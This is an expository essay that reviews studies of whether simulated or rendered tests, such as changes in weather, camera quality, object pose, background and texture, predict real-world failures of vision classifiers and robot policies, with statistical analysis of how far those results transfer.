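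Changing the table height by a few centimetres cut the first policy's success from about 65% to about 10%, while a person close by made little difference. The method predicted this contrast correctly, though one might have expected the reverse because the policy had trained on objects in many positions. Over all 12 conditions, the Spearman correlation between the predicted and real rankings of the conditions was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second.

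The average error in the predicted success rate was 0.10 for the first policy and 0.19 for the second. With 20 attempts, chance alone would make a measured rate miss the true one by about 0.09 on average if the true rate is near 50%, and by less otherwise. So the first policy's error is about what a perfect predictor would get, and the second's is about twice that, though Majumdar and colleagues say that an error of 0.19 is roughly in the range of noise for 20 attempts.

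To test how much the editing mattered, the researchers recalculated the anomaly scores from real pictures of the changed conditions. The rank correlations were 0.6 and 0.8 and the average errors were 0.20 and 0.21, so real pictures were no better overall. With only about 20 real pictures per condition, the comparison is noisy, but the edits don't appear to be the main source of error.

This method is poorly suited to testing whether a factor helps or hurts, because any edit that makes images less familiar to the policy lowers the predicted success rate, whether or not the change does harm. It also misses changes that don't show up in images, such as a heavier object, and its lighting edits don't move shadows as real lighting would.

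The predicted order was still useful. Majumdar and colleagues collected about 100 new demonstrations under each of the three conditions predicted to hurt the policy most (blue light, a changed table height and a blue background) and used them to train the first policy further. Its success under those conditions rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold under other colours of light and background, for which they had collected no new data. They did not collect the same amount of data under conditions predicted to do less harm, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the choice of conditions.

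### Camera quality and weather

A study of eye trackers gives evidence from perception alone, with no robot. Designers of smart glasses have to choose cameras before building the glasses, so they need to know how much a cheaper, blurrier camera would reduce accuracy. In *Digitally Prototype Your Eye Tracker*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2025) scanned the eyes of 195 people and rendered them as cameras in a pair of glasses would see them. They then trained one network on renders and another on real eye images from the same number of people, and measured each network's error in estimating gaze direction.

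Lin and colleagues compared a network trained and run on renders with one trained and run on real images. Before the images were degraded, the median error was 2.99 degrees for the first network and 3.96 degrees for the second. Among the worst 5% of cases, errors started at 8.06 and 13.42 degrees, respectively. As the images were made progressively worse, the correlation between the two networks' errors was above 0.99 for blur, above 0.96 for noise and above 0.7 for brightness.

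Lin and colleagues conclude that a change of X% in simulation should mean a change of about X% in reality. The correlations alone do not establish this, because Pearson's correlation does not depend on scale. Simulated errors that rose from 3 to 6 degrees could correlate perfectly with real errors that rose from 4 to 5, although the first doubled and the second rose by 25%. However, the researchers report that the blur curves had very similar shapes apart from an overall scale factor. When curves differ only in this way, percentage changes carry over but changes in degrees do not.

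The real images in the test were also partly artificial, because Lin and colleagues applied the same blur, noise and brightness edits to them as to the renders. The experiment shows that the same edit affects performance similarly on rendered and real eyes, but not whether simulated blur acts like the blur of a cheap lens. They also had no real images for comparison when they moved the camera, which is the change for which a 3D renderer is most useful.

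Gaidon and colleagues faced the same limit when they changed the weather, light and camera angle in their cloned driving videos. The table gives the change in each tracker's average accuracy, in percentage points.

| Change to the clone | DP-MCF | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | −45.2 | −57.4 |
| Rain | −7.8 | −12.0 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −6.3 |
| Camera turned 15° left | −8.1 | −4.5 |
| Camera turned 15° right | −2.9 | −5.9 |
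| Morning | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Overcast | −2.0 | −4.0 |

Every change lowered both trackers' accuracy, fog by far the most. Even on rendered images, the order of the other factors depended on the tracker. Turning the camera left was the second most harmful change for DP-MCF but the second least harmful for MDP.

Gaidon and colleagues argued that these effects should carry over because the trackers scored almost the same on the unchanged clones as on the real videos. The gap equation also requires the gap in fog, which they couldn't measure because they had no foggy versions of the real videos. Their rain was a simple particle effect that left out how drops on the camera bend light, so real rain could easily reduce accuracy by more than the 8 to 12 points they measured. It is safer to conclude that fog does serious harm than to rely on the figure of 45 or 57 points.

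### Synthetic and real bad weather

Researchers can compare simulated and real weather with less effort by editing photographs. Standard edits, such as added noise, blur or artificial fog, are called synthetic corruptions. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested networks that label every pixel of an image on both edited photographs and real photographs of streets in bad conditions. Averaged over all the corruptions, the networks' scores on the edited photographs had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on the real ones. The correlation was 0.867 between artificial and real snow, but only 0.349 between artificial and real fog, and 0.270 between the brightness edit and real night. The standard brightness edit makes a picture lighter, which may be one reason for its weak correlation with night.

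*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern but concludes, more optimistically, that researchers need not go out to photograph such conditions. The weak correlations for fog and brightness don't support that conclusion. Both comparisons also concern which networks cope best with bad weather, not whether or how much the weather harms them.

Part of the 0.759 may also reflect general quality, because a better network tends to score higher on every test. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, showed how to remove this effect, using 204 image classifiers. Suppose classifier A falls from 80% on ordinary photographs to 75% on a harder set, and classifier B falls from 90% to 76%. B still scores higher on the harder set, but A has lost much less. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts accuracy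 on the harder set from ordinary accuracy, and defined a model's effective robustness as

ρ = accuracy on the harder set − accuracy the curve predicts.

They found a correlation of only 0.24 between models' effective robustness on corrupted pictures and their effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that Recht and colleagues had collected to reproduce the original ImageNet test. No single corruption consistently predicted robustness across their real test sets. Brightness and blur did better than most, but models trained on brightened or blurred pictures were not much more robust on the real sets.

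This is strong evidence against treating an average over corruptions as a general measure of robustness to real change, but weaker evidence against claims about a particular factor. ImageNetV2's photographs differ from ImageNet's in many small, unplanned ways, rather than by containing more fog or noise, so no single factor in the synthetic tests corresponds to the change. The comparisons with real snow and fog test the same factor in synthetic and real images, and whether the synthetic result transferred depended on the kind of weather.

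### When the sign is hidden or reversed

A harmful factor can look harmless in simulation if the model's accuracy on clean renders is already very low, as it was on Leclerc and colleagues' mug. Pumacay and colleagues could not judge how friction or mass affected two policies that work from 2D images, because those policies failed the relevant tasks even with nothing changed. On some other tasks, the percentage change was undefined for the same reason.

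A simulated range that differs from the real one can also change the answer. In the eye-tracker study, Lin and colleagues multiplied the brightness by values from 0.01 to 100, and errors rose sharply at both ends. A tester who rendered only the dark half of that range would conclude that more light helps, even though it hurts in the bright half. Colosseum has a similar mismatch. In its simulated peg task, the size of the handled object ranged from normal to 1.5 times normal, but the printed objects for the real robot were 20% larger and 20% smaller than normal.

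*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, measured properties of real photographs taken in rain and snow, and required each level of its synthetic weather to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real values. This useful precaution keeps the strength of the synthetic weather realistic on those properties. The paper notes that it does not check whether the ranking of models carries over to real weather.

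Difficulty levels in simulation can be unreliable in the same way as ranges. In *The Imitator Game* (2026), a benchmark for robots that copy demonstrations, simulation scores dipped at one level because of how the researchers built the tasks. They therefore reported only the overall simulation result and used the real robot to judge which levels were hard.

Finally, an interaction between two factors, such as lighting and background, can reverse the sign of a factor's effect between simulation and reality, even when the renders are perfect. In the invented example below, the classifier is equally accurate on renders and photographs of the same scene.

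| Background | Accuracy in normal light (%) | Accuracy under a spotlight (%) | Effect (points) | Share of renders (%) | Share of photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 80 | 70 | −10 | 50 | 90 |
| Dark | 50 | 65 | +15 | 50 | 10 |

The spotlight raises average accuracy by 2.5 points on the renders and lowers it by 7.5 points on the photographs, because the two sets contain different mixtures of backgrounds. A tester can avoid being misled by these averages by reporting the effect separately for each background. Different mixtures of poses can cause the same problem.

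In the robot studies, strong interactions between pairs of factors seem uncommon. Xie and colleagues tested all 21 pairs of seven factors in simulation. For 16 pairs, the success rate with both changes was within 6% of the rate with only the more harmful one. On the real robot, the success rate was 52.8% with a new table texture and 50.0% when the surrounding objects were also new. Each rate comes from 36 attempts, so the difference could be due to chance.

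Success falls further when more factors change at once. Changing every factor cut PerAct's simulated success in Colosseum from 34.5% to 6.4%. The factors need not interact to produce this drop, since 14 factors that each removed about 11% of the remaining successes would have the same result. But some factors do overlap physically. Pumacay and colleagues noticed that coloured light could greatly change how an object looked to the robot, much as repainting it would. A policy that is sensitive to object colour may therefore appear to have a separate weakness to light.

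## Are the worst poses in simulation also the worst for real objects?

An upside-down fire truck is easy to render but hard to photograph, so testers have many renders of objects in different poses and few matching photographs. Existing comparisons suggest that most poses that make a classifier fail on renders also make it fail on photographs. They give much less support to the claim that the worst pose in simulation is also the worst for the real object.

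### The claim that 97% of poses fail

Alcorn, Li and colleagues reported in *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019) that classifiers mislabel 97% of the poses of familiar objects. They bought about 100 3D models and kept the 30 best, all of things found near roads, such as school buses and traffic lights. They rendered each object on a plain background, turned it by random angles about all three axes, and placed it near or far from the camera, anywhere that kept its centre in the frame. Inception-v3, a Google classifier with 77.45% accuracy on ImageNet photographs, labelled the images. The median share of correct labels across the 30 objects was 3.09%, so the 97% is the error rate for a typical object.

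The same classifier was right 83.23% of the time when the objects stayed upright and rotated only about the vertical axis. The digital objects were therefore recognisable, and the failures came from their poses.

The 97% depends heavily on which poses the researchers sampled. Most of the correct answers came from poses close to the camera, so some of the failures probably reflect small objects, not odd angles. Drawing each of the three angles uniformly also oversamples orientations with a pitch near a right angle. And some views don't contain enough information for anyone to name the object. Alcorn and colleagues call assigning an arbitrary pose to one of the classes an ill-posed task. The figure is best read as evidence that classifiers recognise these objects in only a small part of the possible poses, not as an estimate of how often they fail on photographs, which rarely show a fire truck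 from below.

Many correctly classified poses are also close to ones that cause errors. The researchers took 100 correctly classified poses of each object and tried 100 random values of one setting at a time. Typically, the smallest change that caused an error was about 8° in pitch, 9° in roll or 10° in yaw. This matters for any comparison with photographs, because a person placing a real object by hand can easily be a few degrees out.

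### Failures that several networks share

Alcorn and colleagues then tested whether other networks fail on the same renders. For each object they chose 1,350 images that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with at least 90% confidence. AlexNet and ResNet-50, both classifiers trained on ImageNet, mislabelled 99.9% and 99.4% of them. YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs, failed on 75.5%. The researchers concluded that the problem transfers across datasets, models and tasks.

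Here "transfer" means that a failure on one network also occurs on another. All the networks were tested on the same renders, so they would also share any failure that the rendering caused. If a digital bus lacks the dirt and fine detail of a real underside, every network is given the same unnaturally smooth surface, and this would be part of the shared gap in the gap equation. Agreement between networks is therefore evidence that a failure isn't specific to Inception-v3, but it can't show that the failure would occur on a photograph.

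The AlexNet result is weak evidence even about transfer between networks. AlexNet mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of these objects, whether or not Inception-v3 had failed on them, so its 99.9% error rate on Inception-v3's failures adds almost nothing. The YOLOv3 result is stronger evidence because YOLOv3 did much worse on the poses that Inception-v3 had failed on. On 13 objects, it was right on 81.03% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had classified correctly and on 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled. The second rate varied widely by object. It was 0.3% for the school bus and 69.85% for a pair of jeans.

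A result about vehicles gives better evidence that pose itself causes the failures. The researchers varied the pitch and roll of 15 four-wheeled vehicles, and at 83% of the sampled poses Inception-v3 mislabelled all 15. A flaw in one vehicle's digital model can't explain a failure shared by all 15, but a flaw common to all the renders, such as the empty background, could.

### Comparisons with photographs from elsewhere

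Alcorn and colleagues also paired photographs with renders. They found web photographs of 17 objects whose exact product they had as a 3D model, such as a particular year's Mercedes. They erased the object from each photograph, filled in the background, and rendered the 3D model in its place in the same pose. Inception-v3 gave the photograph and the render the same label in 40 of 56 pairs (71.43%).

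The researchers collected 150 web photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each of their 30 main objects, and made a matching render of each. Inception-v3 also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders whose photographs looked unlike the training images. It correctly labelled about 45% of the renders whose photographs looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. The researchers took the 98.3% figure as confirmation that the bad poses they had found transfer to the real world.

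The 98.3% figure is the share of photographic failures that recur on renders, but a tester who has found a rendered failure wants to know the chance that it will recur on a photograph. If a classifier fails on about 97% of random renders anyway, almost any photographic failure in an odd pose will have a failing render to match it. The experiment can't show whether renders are harder to classify than photographs, because it didn't test whether Inception-v3 also correctly labels renders of the odd poses that it labels correctly in photographs.

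When the researchers replaced the real object with a digital one, 45% of the failures on ordinary-looking photographs disappeared. Something about the real object, such as wear or an unusual design, probably caused those failures, and a rendered pose test would have missed them.

The researchers also filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, and extracted the frames that Inception-v3 mislabelled. The model recognised the same objects in ordinary poses. This shows that some poses of real objects cause errors, but not that they are the same poses that cause errors on renders.

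In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses* (2023), Abbas and Deny tested 38 networks on similarly made renders. Their dataset, ObjectPose, has 27,540 images of 17 objects. They rotated each object about one axis at a time, which works out to one image every two degrees, and placed it on two fitting backgrounds and a plain grey one. Every network did worse on unusual poses than on upright ones, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. A very large network trained partly on 300 million images had the smallest drop.

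Part of the accuracy loss at unusual angles may come from the choice of objects. Abbas and Deny kept only objects that ResNet-50 classified with more than 90% accuracy when they were rendered nearly upright. Some of those renders may have been easy because they happened to resemble the training photographs, and that resemblance may not hold at other angles. Objects chosen without this filter would probably show a somewhat smaller loss.

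To test real objects, Abbas and Deny used Common Objects in 3D (CO3D), a collection of videos that workers made by walking around everyday things. They compared accuracy on about 1,000 frames from each of ten categories with accuracy on ImageNetV2 photographs of the same categories, which mostly show objects in their usual pose. Accuracy was on average 5.2% lower on the CO3D frames, a much smaller drop than the 29.5 points on the renders. Abbas and Deny suggest that the workers didn't film many of the strange views that a renderer can produce.

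The explanation is plausible, since people who walk around a chair rarely film it from underneath. But the two kinds of image also show different objects in different settings, so the difference between 29.5 and 5.2 can't be treated as a rendering gap. One of the networks with almost no loss on the real videos, Noisy Student EfficientNet-B7, also did no better on the ObjectPose renders than many networks trained on far fewer images.

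### Rebuilding the renders in a real room

Leclerc and colleagues ran the most direct test by rendering scenes and then photographing real versions of them. They chose household objects that already had 3D models in a public collection and bought and scanned others. They also built a digital copy of a real studio room, matching its shape, materials and lighting as closely as they could.

They first rendered the objects in this digital room in a range of realistic poses and positions, and recorded which renders ResNet-18 classified correctly. For each object, they selected five renders that ResNet-18 got right and five that it got wrong, then recreated each scene in the real room. Someone put the object roughly in place and used a phone app that laid the render, or just its outlines, over the live camera picture. They adjusted the object and camera until the two pictures lined up, then took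 the photograph. They ran ResNet-18 on each photograph and compared the result with its result on the matching render.

The outcomes agreed for 85% of the pairs. Agreement tended to be higher for objects made of simple, non-metallic materials, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for metallic ones, such as the hammer and drill. Leclerc and colleagues suggest that more careful digital textures might help, but say a larger study is needed to find out. Each object had only ten pairs, so its agreement rate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points if the true rate is 85%. The pattern across materials is therefore more credible than the rate for any one object.

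They also calculated two predictive values for each object. The positive predictive value is the share of correctly classified renders whose photographs the model also classified correctly. The negative predictive value is the share of misclassified renders whose photographs it also misclassified. "Positive" here refers to a correct classification, which could confuse a tester who is looking for failures. Each value is based on five photographs per object, so a different result on one photograph changes it by 20 percentage points.

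Because each object contributed equal numbers of passes and failures, the overall agreement is the average of the two overall predictive values. These values add up to about 170%, and neither can exceed 100%, so each is at least about 70%. In this experiment, therefore, at least about 70% of the failures found on renders recurred on photographs. The 170% total also means that ResNet-18 was right about 70 percentage points more often on photographs of poses it had passed in simulation than on photographs of poses it had failed.

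The equal numbers also make the 85% agreement more meaningful. If the photographs had been unrelated to the renders, the outcomes would have agreed about half the time, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. By contrast, with the poses that Alcorn and colleagues sampled, a useless simulator that always predicted failure would have been right for about 97% of the renders.

Some of the 15% disagreement probably comes from small errors in lining up the hand-held phone with the object, rather than from rendering. Inception-v3's sensitivity to turns of 8° to 10° suggests that such errors can change its prediction, so it might classify two photographs of the same arrangement differently. Repeating some of the photographs would have shown how much disagreement to expect from this cause alone.

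Other features of the experiment probably made agreement higher than an ordinary tester would get. Few testers have an exact digital copy of a real room, and Leclerc and colleagues did most of their own background experiments in downloaded panoramas. The poses were also realistic. The tool's web page gives extreme viewpoints and poses as examples of failures that transfer, but results for a mug turned on a studio table are weak evidence about an overturned bus. The comparison also records only whether the classifier was right, so a hammer classified as a spoon in the render and a wrench in the photograph would still count as agreement.

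### How many real failures would the renders have found?

The high agreement means that a rendered test finds about 85% of real failures only if the classifier fails on about half the renders, as it did by design among the selected pairs.

Suppose both predictive values are 85% and the classifier gets 900 of 1,000 rendered poses right. Of the 100 failures, 85 recur on photographs. The classifier also fails on photographs of 15% of the 900 poses it got right, or 135. It therefore fails on photographs of 220 poses, and only 85 of those (39%) also failed in the renders. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of accuracy.

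| Accuracy on renders (%) | Real failures per 1,000 poses | Flagged by the renders | Share flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 425 | 85 |
| 80 | 290 | 170 | 59 |
| 90 | 220 | 85 | 39 |
| 98 | 164 | 17 | 10 |

As a classifier does better on renders, testing on them finds a smaller share of its failures on real objects, because most of those failures then occur at the many poses it passed in simulation. A developer with a good classifier could fix every failure found in simulation and still be left with most of the real ones.

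The share of real failures that a tester misses depends mostly on how often poses that pass in simulation also pass in photographs. Suppose a tester photographs equal numbers of rendered passes and failures, and 85% of the results agree. This could happen if every pass recurred but only 70% of failures did. If the model was 90% accurate on 1,000 rendered poses, 70 of those poses would then fail in photographs, and the renders would have flagged all of them. Agreement would also be 85% if every failure recurred but only 70% of passes did. In that case, 370 poses would fail in photographs, and the renders would have flagged 27% of them. Testers naturally want to photograph the failures they have found, but they can learn how many they are missing only by photographing some of the passes.

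By the same calculation, renders would overstate the real error rate of a classifier that fails in almost every pose. Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the renders of Alcorn and colleagues correctly. If the 85% values applied to them, it would be wrong on about 83% of matching photographs instead of 97%, so it would still fail in most sampled poses.

These calculations assume that the predictive values stay at 85% whatever the classifier's accuracy. In practice they probably vary, because when failures are rare, a larger share of them are borderline cases, where a small rendering error can change the outcome. A simple model of how rendered and real scores relate shows how much this assumption matters.

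### Why the worst render looks less bad in a photograph

As the gap equation implied, a search for the lowest rendered score selects for rendering errors as well as hard poses, so the model usually scores higher on a photograph of the chosen pose. To estimate how much higher, researchers can give each pose a graded score, such as accuracy averaged over many backgrounds, instead of just marking it right or wrong.

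The size of the correction depends on the correlation between rendered and real scores. Measure each score as a number of standard deviations below its own average, and suppose a straight line relates the two. Then

expected real score = r × rendered score,

where r is the correlation. With r = 0.6, a pose 3 standard deviations worse than average on renders is expected to be 1.8 worse on photographs. For example, if pose scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 10 points on both kinds of image, a pose that scores 30% on renders should score about 42% on photographs. If the scores also follow the usual bell curve, individual cases will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 8 points.

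Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It is separate from the shared gap, so a tester who corrects the renders for a known 15-point gap would still expect the worst pose to look less bad in real images than in the corrected renders.

As the table shows, the worst of 1,000 rendered poses should score about 3.2 standard deviations below average if the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The worst of 1,000 real poses would then be the same number of standard deviations below the real average.

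| Correlation between rendered and real scores | Expected real score of the chosen pose (standard deviations below average) | Chance it is as bad as the worst real pose is expected to be (%) | Chance it is among the worst 10% of real poses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 1 | 37 |
| 0.6 | 1.9 | 5 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 23 | over 99 |

A correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real scores gives less than a one-in-four chance of finding a pose as bad as the worst real one. But a correlation of 0.6 is enough to find a pose that is probably among the worst tenth. The exact percentages are only a guide because they assume that pose scores are independent, and an object turned by one more degree usually gets a similar score.

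The photographs by Leclerc and colleagues give a rough idea of which row applies. If half of the poses fail on both renders and photographs and the scores follow a bell curve, agreement and correlation are related by

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π.

Agreement of 85% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.89, and an object with seven matching outcomes out of ten would have a correlation of about 0.59. These conversions hold if the selected renders were typical passes and failures. If they were clear-cut cases, the correlation over all poses would be lower.

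The same model gives a different estimate of how many real failures the renders miss. If the correlation is 0.89 and the classifier fails on 10% of poses in both settings, about 68% of rendered failures would recur on photographs, and the renders would flag about 68% of real failures. The earlier calculation put the share flagged at 39% because it held both predictive values at 85%, which implies that the classifier fails more than twice as often on photographs as on renders. Photographs of a random sample of poses would show which assumption is closer to the truth. Under either assumption, a rendered test of a good classifier misses a substantial share of the real failures.

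Part of the shrinkage comes from chance in the test. If each pose's score is an average over only 20 backgrounds, the lowest of 1,000 such scores will be low in large part because of an unlucky draw of backgrounds. A tester can remove this bias without taking real photos by rendering the chosen pose again on fresh backgrounds. Errors in the digital object will remain, because they appear in every new render. Trying a second 3D model of the same class, or a second renderer, would expose some of them.

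A stronger search makes the problem worse. Alcorn and colleagues searched for poses that would make Inception-v3 give a particular wrong answer. Random search succeeded in a median of 78% of attempts, while a method that repeatedly adjusted the pose to raise the classifier's confidence in the wrong answer succeeded in 92%. The second method responds to everything in the image that affects the classifier, including the renderer's mistakes, so it can settle on a pose that works only because of them. The researchers didn't photograph the poses that these searches found.

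### One pose, a group of poses or the whole order

A tester who renders a mug in 1,000 poses could name the worst pose, say that the classifier does badly whenever the inside of the mug is in view, or rank all the poses from easiest to hardest. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

Even in simulation, it is hard to justify calling one pose the worst. If the score is only right or wrong, all the failed poses tie, and for the typical object in Alcorn and colleagues' study, 97% of the sampled poses failed. Choosing among them requires a finer score, such as the classifier's confidence, which would also have to carry over to photographs. A turn of 8° can change a classification from right to wrong, which also suggests that the exact angle matters less than the general view. An engineer who photographs only one precise pose may miss equally bad ones nearby.

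Claims about a group of poses have better support. For all 38 networks that Abbas and Deny tested, accuracy fell as they turned the object away from upright. When the turn changed which side faced the camera, accuracy was lowest at 90°. This pattern doesn't depend on one network or one digital object. Ball-shaped objects are an exception, which makes sense because they look much the same from every side. Alcorn and colleagues found Inception-v3 far more accurate on them than on other objects across all poses, and Leclerc and colleagues found ResNet-18's accuracy less sensitive to orientation for tennis balls and baseballs than for drills.

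Some views that are easy in renders also seem easy in real images. Inception-v3 did well on renders of upright objects turned about the vertical axis, and the networks in Abbas and Deny's study lost little accuracy on videos made by people walking around objects. The two results come from different networks and different objects, so they support only the general point that seeing an upright object from another side reduces accuracy modestly.

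Averaging over a group of poses doesn't cancel errors shared by the whole group. If the scan of a drill includes a reflection on its underside, every view from below will show it. Leclerc and colleagues mapped how accurate ResNet-18 was when each part of an object's surface was in view. They describe the patterns as hypotheses, for example that a mug is easier to recognise from below. Their photographs don't test these hypotheses, because they selected the ten scenes for each object by whether the classifier had been right, not by which part was showing. Photographing several real mugs from below and from the side would test the mug hypothesis directly.

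Ranking all the poses would take the most photographs. Five passes and five failures per object can show that the failures are harder as a group, but not whether the hardest failure on renders is also the hardest on photographs. The 85% agreement doesn't measure rank agreement either, since it would be the same if the five failures ranked in reverse order on photographs.

Training a model on the poses it gets wrong can also leave it weak on other objects. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on renders of their 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. Its median error on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven 3D objects it hadn't trained on was still 89.2%. A developer who retested only on the original digital objects would have concluded that the weakness was almost gone.

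## What does a rendered test show about a model's reliance on a hidden cue?

Leclerc and colleagues found that ResNet-18 did worse on their digital mug when the inside was in view, but this result didn't explain why. They looked through ImageNet, noticed that its mugs usually contain coffee, and guessed that the classifier recognises a mug partly by its contents. When they rendered the mug with different liquids, the classifier's predictions changed with the liquid.

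It takes four premises to conclude from this result that ResNet-18 also relies on coffee when it labels photographs. Renders can test some of these premises better than others.

| Premise | What renders can test |
|---|---|
| The model recognises the object on clean renders. | All of it. The tester measures clean-render accuracy before changing anything. |
| Only the named factor changed. | Most of it. The scene files record every setting, but some factors cannot change alone. |
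| The answer changed because of the named cue, and not because of something that changed with it. | Part of it. Extra renders can rule out the rival cues that the tester thinks of. |
| The model reaches its answers on photographs in the same way. | None of it. |

Changing a single factor can change several possible cues at once. Adding coffee to a rendered mug also puts a dark disc inside the rim, hides the bottom and adds a flat, shiny surface, and the model could be responding to any of these.

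### Does the model recognise the object at all?

ResNet-18 classified only 13.4% of the clean mug renders correctly, so the liquid experiment shows little about how the network recognises mugs. Its scores for several labels may be nearly tied on these images, in which case almost any visible change could change the predicted label.

In the experiment's main result, the network's prediction stayed the same across all the liquids at only 20.7% of viewpoints. This figure falls as the tester tries more mixtures, so a low value does not by itself show strong dependence on the liquid. If each of 15 mixtures independently had a 90% chance of leaving the label unchanged, the label would survive all 15 at 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, of viewpoints, although any single change of liquid would rarely matter. Leclerc and colleagues also report no comparison with an equally visible change that should be irrelevant,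 such as a slightly different glaze.

Testers can reduce the problem by counting only the images that the model gets right to begin with. Ruiz, Bargal and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing*, built a whole method on this idea. They rendered 92 digital objects in a kitchen under 27 kinds of lighting and compared two families of classifier, ConvNext and Swin. All the networks scored between 81% and 87% on ImageNet photographs but only 21% to 43% on the full set of renders. To separate the effect of a factor from this general weakness, the researchers chose an easy reference condition for each factor and calculated

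conserved share = images right in both conditions ÷ images right in the reference condition.

When the camera moved from 45° above the object to directly overhead, for example, the best network kept about 73% of its correct answers.

The conserved share is misleading when a model is rarely right in the reference condition. If a network labels 13.4% of renders correctly, and its success on one render has no bearing on its success on the next, then only 13.4% of its correct answers will survive any change. The tester would see an 87% fall and might attribute it to the factor being tested. Ruiz and colleagues avoided this by choosing objects that the networks recognised well. They dropped iPods and paintbrushes, which all the networks recognised poorly, and on full-sized objects the two largest networks had the right label in their top five guesses more than 90% of the time.

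The measure also scores each network only on the images it got right, so the set differs between networks. ConvNext recognised more of the renders than Swin did, so its set probably included harder ones. This should have put ConvNext at a disadvantage, but it still kept more of its correct answers than Swin when the pose changed.

Whether a vision model recognises an object can depend on the renderer. In *VoLo*, Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) tried to run a robot system in several simulators. Its vision models had trained almost entirely on real images. In scenes from MuJoCo, a physics simulator with simple graphics, a detector prompted to find a mug, plate or basket often found nothing or the wrong thing. Models meant to trace an object's outline produced no outline or traced a different object. On flat-shaded scenes, a model that points at things pointed to the centre of the image.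 The same kinds of model worked on scenes from Isaac Sim, whose renderer traces the paths of light.

Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to the renderer because they recurred in other benchmarks built on MuJoCo. They give no failure rates and did not render the same objects both ways, so differences between the digital objects may explain part of the contrast. Still, the pointing model's failures could mislead a tester. If someone moved a mug from the middle of a flat-shaded picture to the side, the model's answer would go from right to wrong, and the tester might report that the model relies on central position, even though it would not have found the mug in either picture.

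### Changing one thing at a time

The liquid experiment isolates the liquid's effect well, since the mug, studio and camera position stayed the same while the liquid varied. The background experiments isolate the background's effect less well, because the panorama behind the mug also lights it, so changing the background changes the lighting too.

Ruiz and colleagues ran into the same difficulty. When they moved the camera around an object, the light changed along with the view, because many scenes had a window behind the object. They therefore ran a second test in which they kept the camera still and turned the object. ConvNext's lead over Swin was smaller in this test, and the researchers inferred that part of its lead in the first came from handling changes in light better. The second test doesn't fully separate viewpoint from light, since a turning object still catches the light on different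 surfaces.

Some cues cannot be separated even in principle. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) used controlled images to find out which cues vision-language models use to judge depth. One is linear perspective, the way parallel lines converge with distance, which the researchers controlled by adding texture to the ground. But a camera sees the ground only from above, and from there distant objects also appear higher in the picture, which is itself a depth cue. The researchers could therefore compare raised views with and without the texture, but could not show perspective without the height cue.

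### Coffee or a dark disc?

Leclerc and colleagues filled the mug with mixtures of water, milk and coffee, and kept only the viewpoints that showed the inside. The network was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the liquid was coffee. Adding water moved its answers toward "bucket" and "cup", and adding milk toward "pill bottle". This is better evidence for the coffee hypothesis than the 20.7% figure, because it confirms the hypothesis's prediction about which liquid should favour the right label.

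Coffee was also the darkest of the three liquids. A dark disc inside a paler rim may make the mug's opening easier to detect, while the pale surface of milk may look like a lid. On this explanation, the network relies on contrast at the rim and has learned nothing about drinks. Leclerc and colleagues could have distinguished the two explanations with a few more renders, such as a mug full of black paint or an empty mug with a dark glaze inside.

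The remedy depends on which cue the model relies on. If the cue is coffee, the developer should collect photographs of mugs that are empty or hold other drinks. If the cue is contrast, the developer needs photographs of mugs whose insides range from light to dark, and photographs of mugs full of tea would change little.

### Missing context or too much clutter?

For the background experiment, Leclerc and colleagues rendered the mug in all 408 of their panoramas. ResNet-18 did best on backgrounds with tags such as "skies", "field" and "mountain", and worst on those tagged "indoor", "city" and "building". A classifier that expects mugs on desks and kitchen tables should instead do best indoors.

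The researchers suggest that clutter explains the pattern. They measured each panorama's complexity by running an edge-detection filter over it and averaging the brightness of the result, and found that the network mislabelled the mug more often on complex backgrounds. Clutter could cause errors because edges behind the mug obscure its outline, or because the surroundings suggest a different object. Some evidence supports the second explanation. The network's second most common answer was "traffic light" on a pavement and "birdhouse" beside a pond, although neither object was there. So the network did respond to context, but the context favoured wrong labels.

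Missing context and clutter require opposite fixes. If the network needed a familiar setting, its developer would add photographs of mugs in fields and on beaches to break the link with kitchens. If clutter is the problem, the developer would add photographs of mugs on crowded desks. A developer who had read only that "the classifier is sensitive to background" could easily add photographs of mugs in fields, where this network already does best.

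Lighting is a third possible explanation, since a panorama of open sky lights a mug differently from one of a room. A tester could check this by lighting every scene with the same panorama and changing only the background behind the mug. Other results from the same study suggest that clutter alone does not explain the differences in accuracy. Across all 16 kinds of object, average accuracy was five times lower on a background called "gray pier" than on one called "factory yard", though the pier is the emptier scene, judging by the names. The network was generally very accurate on an orange at twice its normal size, but it failed on the orange in one well-lit mountain scene, even though mountains were among the best backgrounds for the mug.

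### What a zebra-skinned lemon reveals

The texture experiment has the strongest result of the three. Leclerc and colleagues wrapped eight digital objects in seven animal skins, including zebra, snake and elephant, and rendered them in various poses. Each skin cut ResNet-18's accuracy by 90% to 95% on images it had labelled correctly with the original surface. Rarely recognised objects are probably less of a problem here, because objects such as the mug would have contributed few images, and easily recognised ones such as the lemon would have contributed many.

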